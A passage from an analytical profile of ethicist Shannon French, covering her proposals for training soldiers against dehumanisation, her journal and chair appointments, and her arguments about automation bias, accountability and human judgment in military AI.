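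French and Jack themselves think that cold objectification probably drove most of the killing in the Nazi death camps. So objectifying people does not prevent atrocities, even if it is better than hating them. If anything prevents them, it is a limit on whom soldiers may objectify and for how long. French and Jack look for that limit in the warrior's code, the subject French had started with.

French and Jack propose teaching troops how authority and dehumanisation affect people, including the troops themselves. Troops would practise switching quickly between the two ways of thinking, and learn to objectify only in response to a particular threat and never to objectify a whole population. Commanders would watch for warning signs and take soldiers at risk out of combat. Lessons on the local culture would help troops to see civilians as people. French and Jack also suggest that armies might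 one day test recruits' ability to switch before sending them to fight.

Leaders have a further reason to punish atrocities quickly. In one experiment that French and Jack cite, people who learned that their own group had been violent towards another began to see the victims as less human, apparently to relieve their guilt. If soldiers react the same way, one massacre makes the next more likely, even among troops who took no part in the first.

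With Jack, Joseph Thomas and others, French developed these ideas into a proposal called Neuro-Ethics Training for Combat Operations, which they presented at European conferences in 2014 and 2018. It was still a proposal in late 2020, when her curriculum vitae listed an article on it as in the works. In *Military Neuro-Interventions*, French and Sandstrom (2019) considered direct interventions in soldiers' brains and suggested that helping troops to move between the two networks might produce a healthier balance of empathy and analysis. The training is plausible, but whether it would reduce atrocities remains an open question. Atrocities are rare, so even a good trial would need a great many soldiers to show an effect.

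### Journals, societies and the Shelton chair

French's longest editorial connection is with the Journal of Military Ethics. From 2002 to 2007 she edited its series of book discussions and wrote at least seven of them herself. She began with Mark Osiel's *Obeying Orders*, on atrocity and military discipline, and later included two of Steven Pressfield's novels about ancient Greek warfare. She has been an associate editor since 2007. Associate editors typically help to assess submissions and find reviewers, so the post gives French some influence over what the field publishes.

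She had more control over the International Journal of Ethical Leadership, which she edited from 2012 to 2025. The Inamori Center publishes it with the University of Akron Press, in print and free online. It contains scholarly articles and transcripts of the centre's events. One volume's contributors include four winners of the Inamori prize, academics and a teacher of tactics from the US Army's staff college. Special volumes carry the winning essays from a graduate writing competition in several languages. Readers downloaded the journal's contents nearly 51,000 times between 2020 and mid-2025, including about 13,000 times in the final year. That is a respectable audience for a small journal, though downloads do not show how much other scholars use the work.

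French joined the editorial board of the Journal of Character and Leadership Integration in 2018 and that of the Texas National Security Review in 2020. Board members usually advise the editors and review some articles, a much smaller job than running a journal.

The International Society for Military Ethics brings together philosophers, officers and chaplains. French belonged to its North American branch from 1997, when it was still called the Joint Services Conference on Professional Ethics, and sat on the executive board from 2016 to 2018. Case Western Reserve became the society's host institution, and French organised its 2018 conference there. She has been active in the European branch since 2012 and spoke at its 2025 meeting in Madrid.

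She also held the Shelton chair, which serves the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The businessman Ross Perot funded the chair through his foundation, according to the CGSC Foundation's *Ethics Symposium*. French helped plan the college's annual ethics symposium, looked for speakers and mentored students writing papers. From 2017 to 2019 every student on the college's main course for staff officers had to attend the symposium, so she was again addressing many officers, this time in mid-career.

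The faculty page's dates for the chair, 2010 to 2017, are wrong. The CGSC Foundation's *Person of the Month March 2017* (2017) records that French took it up on 1 February 2017, as her curriculum vitae implies. The CGSC Foundation also names two earlier holders, John Mark Mattox and Daniel Bell, who between them held it from November 2011 to April 2016. French still held the chair in April 2023, when she gave the main address at a symposium on just war theory and Ukraine, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Talking Ethics in Kansas*. Paul Miller of Georgetown University had replaced her by January 2026 (CGSC Foundation, 2026).

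### Leaving the centre

French stepped down from the Inamori chair and as director of the centre at the end of 2025, and stopped editing its journal. Case Western Reserve's faculty page gives no reason for her decision. She may have wanted more time for her unfinished book on technology and ethics, for which she had taken a sabbatical in 2022, her first in nearly 14 years as director. She left partway through a five-year plan for the centre, which included raising money for at least two new professorships in ethics.

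Her successor did not stay long. Case Western Reserve University's *Eileen Anderson named director* reports that the trustees confirmed Anderson, an anthropologist who studies young people's mental health, as director and Inamori Professor on 20 January 2026. Later that year the university made Trecasa interim director and said it would start a national search in the autumn, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Beth Trecasa named interim director of the Inamori International Center for Ethics*.

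## How French came to write on artificial intelligence in war

French began working on new military technology about a year after moving to Cleveland, well before she wrote about artificial intelligence. In 2009 she co-founded the Consortium on Emerging Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security (CETMONS). Its members studied the ethical, legal and social issues raised by military inventions that would also have civilian uses. They met at Case Western Reserve in October 2009 and in the virtual world Second Life in January 2011. French sat on the executive committee and joined research groups on moral boundaries, future veterans and "bioenhanced warfighters".

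At first French was more concerned with technology that alters soldiers than with technology that replaces them. She wrote a section called "Emotions and Honor" for a report on enhanced soldiers that Patrick Lin, Maxwell Mehlman and Keith Abney led. In 2014 the three published a chapter on "super soldiers" with French and five others, including Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology whose work French later drew on.

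In March 2014 French took a co-authored paper on drones and the warrior's code to a conference in Toronto. It came out in 2018 as "Drones, Honor, and Fragmented Sovereignty", with Victoria Sisk and Caroline Bass. A drone pilot still decides whether to fire, so the pilot's honour remains at stake, but artificial intelligence (AI) might take over that decision. The first talk on French's curriculum vitae with AI in its title is "Code of the Robot: Military Virtues and Artificial Intelligence", which she gave in Toledo, Spain, in May 2018. In June 2019 she spoke at Harvard about bringing AI into military decisions, and that December she lectured to Marines at Quantico on reconciling a warrior's code with automated systems.

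By then French was also advising on Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds advanced research. She attended nine workshops of the programme's legal, moral and ethical working group between May 2019 and November 2020. From 2020 to 2022 she took part in "Warring with Machines", a project at the Peace Research Institute Oslo on military AI and virtue ethics.

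DARPA's *Dr. Shannon French* lists her in a session on the ethics of decision-making for autonomous systems at an agency event in October 2022. According to Case Western Reserve University, she has been the ELSI lead or a main researcher on projects for DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, and sits on the ethics board of the Association for Computing Machinery. She is still writing *Artificial Ethics*, a book about how technology affects the ethics of individuals and organisations, which she listed as in progress in 2020.

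In *With AI, we need to … Teach students to probe ethical and societal questions* (Ehrlich, 2025), French described advising a Defense Department agency that was considering an AI surveillance system. The system would scout for hostile combatants in occupied territory to make American troops safer. French and an expert on international law objected that it put civilians at serious risk and would not reliably identify threats. The agency did not go ahead, though French didn't say that their objections were the reason. "Sometimes you have to recognize that AI is the wrong tool," she said. The system sounds like URSA, but she did not name it.

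### Automation bias and the USS Vincennes

French published two chapters on military AI in 2022. In the first, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, she and Lisa Lindsay argue that armed forces should not hand decisions to machines. They begin with how armed forces might do so by accident, through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment over one's own or other evidence.

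Their main evidence is a flight simulator experiment from the late 1990s by Linda Skitka and colleagues. The researchers gave some participants a computer aid and told them that it could be wrong but that their other instruments were fully accurate. These participants noticed only 59 per cent of the problems that the aid failed to announce. Participants without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the same problems, apparently because they kept checking their dials.

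People can also make mistakes by following a machine's instructions. In a small NASA study from 1992, flight crews used an automatic checklist with an instruction to shut down one engine, although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of these crews shut down the less damaged engine, compared with a quarter of the crews using a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews with the automatic checklist discussed less information before deciding.

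The 59 per cent figure covers only the problems that the machine missed, so it does not show that people do worse overall with a machine's help. If people notice every problem an aid flags and 59 per cent of those it misses, the aid has to flag about 93 per cent of problems for its users to catch as many as people working alone. An aid that flags fewer than that is worse than none, but a better one may be worth having despite the bias.

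French and Lindsay's main military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's Aegis radar system misidentified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and nobody in a command crew of 18 disagreed, although the plane was broadcasting civilian signals.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, put more of the blame on the crew. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while men in the ship's combat centre reported it was descending towards them. A crew member had identified the plane as an F-14 after wrongly linking a military signal to it. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their data. If so, the Vincennes is a poor example of automation bias, because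 the crew misread correct data rather than trusting the system too much.

The chapter gives a more suitable example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missiles shot down two allied planes that the system had mistaken for Iraqi rockets. The soldiers in charge could have vetoed the launches but trusted the computer over their own judgment.

### Deskilling, speed and blame

French and Lindsay next worry about ethical deskilling, an idea they take from Vallor, in which people lose the ability to make moral decisions through lack of practice. If virtues come from habit, as Aristotle thought, an officer who spends years watching a machine choose targets is not forming the habits the job requires. Such an officer will be unprepared when the machine breaks down, and may not notice when it starts to exceed what law and ethics permit. French and Lindsay think this also wrongs the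 officer, since good character is among the most valuable things people take from the service.

They compare moral judgment to navigating by the stars. The Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its required courses when satellite navigation took over, then restored it after hearing from the fleet that sailors needed a backup and a way to notice when their electronics were wrong. The comparison is good, but the Navy also kept satellite navigation, which suggests that armed forces could use AI for some decisions and still have officers practise making those decisions themselves. A classroom exercise may not build character as real responsibility does, though. French gave similar advice for students in 2025, when she told Ehrlich that they should not surrender their critical thinking to AI and said of the human brain, "use it or lose it!"

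French and Lindsay also doubt that a country gains much by adopting military AI first. China invented gunpowder in the ninth century, but in their account nobody used it very effectively in war until Islamic troops in Egypt did in the thirteenth. Germany flew the first jet fighters but still lost the Second World War. They recommend researching AI thoroughly, looking for flaws in rivals' systems, and not rushing to deploy it.

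French and Lindsay's examples show that the first adopter does not always win, but not that waiting is safe. They admit that radar and the atomic bomb were vital to the Allied victory. Waiting makes sense if a latecomer can catch up quickly, and we can't tell from history alone whether that is true of AI.

French still suspected in 2025 that salesmanship was behind the hurry. The U.S. Army was to swear in four technology executives, from companies including Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as part-time reserve officers on 13 June that year, according to its *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). French told USA Today that the military's needs had less to do with it than "the tremendous AI hype that's been produced by those very companies", as quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield*.

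The remaining danger is that nobody will be held responsible for a mistake. If a system offers troops a single target, they fire, and innocent people die, investigators could blame the manufacturer, the programmers, the technician or the troops, and may end up holding none of them accountable. Patrick Lin has argued that the law might eventually treat robots somewhat like children, as agents with diminished responsibility. French and Lindsay see no benefit in punishing a machine, and would rather have every decision made by a person who can be held accountable.

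But a person with two seconds to approve a machine's suggestion has little control over the result, and may take the blame for other people's design. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, also warns that responsibility spreads across designers, operators and policymakers, and proposes named roles so that particular people are accountable. This would be a useful addition to French and Lindsay's rule because it also covers the people who make decisions before a battle.

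### The option generator at Haditha

French and Lindsay see a use for AI as an "option generator" that would supply information and several possible courses of action, while people decide. They insist that it never offer only one option, because a single option sounds like an order. They also say people must remain free to reject an option as wrong even when it is legal.

French and Lindsay use the example of Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians on 19 November 2005 after a bomb killed a Marine. Kevin Mullaney and Mitt Regan studied one minute of the incident. They concluded that the Marines, in their emotional state, had missed visual cues about a civilian car, including that it was riding too high to be full of explosives. French and Lindsay imagine a system that scans the scene and reports: "Apparent civilian car detected. Not carrying a heavy load." It might then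 remind the Marines that their rules forbade firing unless someone fired on them, and that nobody was shooting.

French and Lindsay hope that a computer calmly urging restraint could break the momentum. In variations of Milgram's obedience experiments, participants found it easier to defy the man in charge when someone else questioned him. A machine might have the same effect, though the dissenters in Milgram's experiments were people. The plan also relies partly on troops' tendency to defer to computers, which French and Lindsay fear but which would make troops more likely to heed the computer's advice.

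The machine in this example only reports facts and recalls a rule, a more modest and probably safer job than generating options. Machines could offer options when commanders have more time. A commander under stress may see only two choices when there are others, or solve an immediate problem in a way that damages the wider mission. A list of possible courses, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, could help.

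### Triage and "59 percent likely hostile"

The other chapter, French's *War and Technology*, begins with uses of AI that do not involve firing a weapon. One is triage, deciding which of the wounded to treat first. Drawing on work by Sara Gaines, French considers whether an algorithm could spare medics some moral injury by making the hardest of these choices for them. She doubts it, because a medic who followed the algorithm's advice and lost a patient would still wonder whether they should have overruled it.

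French argues that whether medics should defer to a machine depends on the kind of mistakes it makes as well as the number. If medics misjudged ten patients in every hundred, more or less at random, and a machine misjudged only six, all of them women whose chances it underestimated, French thinks it would be unethical to deploy the machine. A utilitarian might answer that it still makes four fewer mistakes, but women would have good reason to object to a system whose errors all fall on them. The best course would be to fix the machine, but people who look only at the total number of mistakes won't know that it needs fixing.

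French also gives an example from her child's summer camp, which used facial recognition to find each family's children in its photographs. The software picked out six pictures for her. One showed a child who looked nothing like hers, and another showed no children at all. She herself found 61 pictures of her child. She says no reasonable person would have made those errors, so people may not know how to guard against them.

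French worries about software that classifies people for soldiers, because the gravest errors in war concern distinction. Daniel Eichler and Ronald Thompson describe an application that warns a soldier that three men are approaching and estimates a 59 per cent chance that they are hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. They acknowledge that a soldier might treat "59 percent likely hostile" as simply "hostile", and propose better training in statistics. French thinks this proposal misses the point. A system that reports where the men are and what they are doing leaves the judgment to the soldier, but one that labels them hostile has already made that judgment, even with a percentage attached.

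Her own proposal with Lindsay does not fully follow this distinction, since the imaginary system at Haditha also announces "Likely civilians detected". French could defend this label because she wants any such system to err towards treating people as noncombatants, and wrongly sparing someone is usually a less serious error than wrongly killing them. But soldiers used to hearing when people are probably civilians may start to take the machine's silence as a sign that people are not civilians. The flight simulator participants made a similar mistake when they took the aid's silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

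A list of options can bias people too. Eichler and Thompson's application offers the soldier three options: investigate further, pass the men on to a drone, or coordinate a strike. The list meets French and Lindsay's requirement of more than one option, but it does not include leaving the men alone. The designer decides which options appear, their order and their wording, and a frightened soldier may not think of any others. French objects to the label in this example but not to the list.

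Having alternatives also does not guarantee that people will consider them. French cites a study of commercial pilots who received a flight plan from a computer. Faced with uncertainty, 40 per cent reasoned less or not at all and deferred to wrong recommendations, although they had tools for exploring other plans. An option generator that shows several plans side by side might do better, but this would need testing. Asking officers for their own plan before showing them the machine's would also help.

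### Arkin's robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin challenges French most directly. He thinks robots could obey the laws of war better than people do. As French presents his case, Arkin cites surveys in which military personnel admitted to unethical views about those laws, and argues that rage and fear overwhelm even trained troops. A robot at Haditha, for example, would not have sought revenge for a dead comrade.

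French answers that Arkin compares real, imperfect people with "theoretical future robots", which makes his claim hard to test. She also thinks war crimes are the exception in disciplined units, and that better training and leadership can make them rarer. Some soldiers show remarkable restraint. In Somalia in 1992, Colonel Michael Campbell refused to fire on three enemy tanks whose turrets were turning towards his troops, though his superiors and subordinates urged him to attack. Then the hatches opened, and Somali children who had been playing inside climbed out. French asks how much harder it would have been to hold fire if an AI system had identified the tanks as urgent targets.

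Campbell's hesitation is a single case, so it doesn't show how often people hesitate. French's work on dehumanisation suggests that ordinary people give in to pressure quite easily, which supports Arkin's argument. Her better reply is about responsibility, and it follows the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who warns of a "moral vacuum" when technology determines that a killing is permissible and no person has made that decision. This objection would apply even to a robot that never broke the law.

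Autonomous weapons are already in use. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 with drones that their operators could not control. The drones were looking for fuel canisters near a petrol station, but one miscalculated its path and killed three civilians. The attack doesn't refute Arkin, who wants robots designed to obey the law, but it shows that armies may use autonomous weapons before such robots exist.

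Some of French's other claims about AI have dated as well. She wrote in 2022 that AI might not live up to its sales pitches for decades, if ever, and that a child who has seen only cartoon turtles can recognise a real one, while AI systems could not. Current models can recognise both. She also doubted that anyone was close to fielding an AI system for triage, and quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey's view that a robot could detect little more through its sensors than that something was human. With Lindsay, she predicted that talented human strategists would prevail until machines became as flexible as the human mind.

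Her points about deskilling, responsibility and the kinds of error do not depend on how capable the machine is. Automation bias may get worse as systems improve, because someone who has seen a machine be right many times has little reason to check it.

But better machines make it harder to defend French and Lindsay's conclusion that an AI system's advice should never take precedence over human judgment, instinct and experience. If fair tests showed that a system mistook civilians for fighters half as often as officers do, an officer who routinely overruled it on instinct would probably kill more civilians. French could reply that an officer, unlike a machine, can take responsibility for those deaths, but Arkin would presumably think it more important to prevent them.
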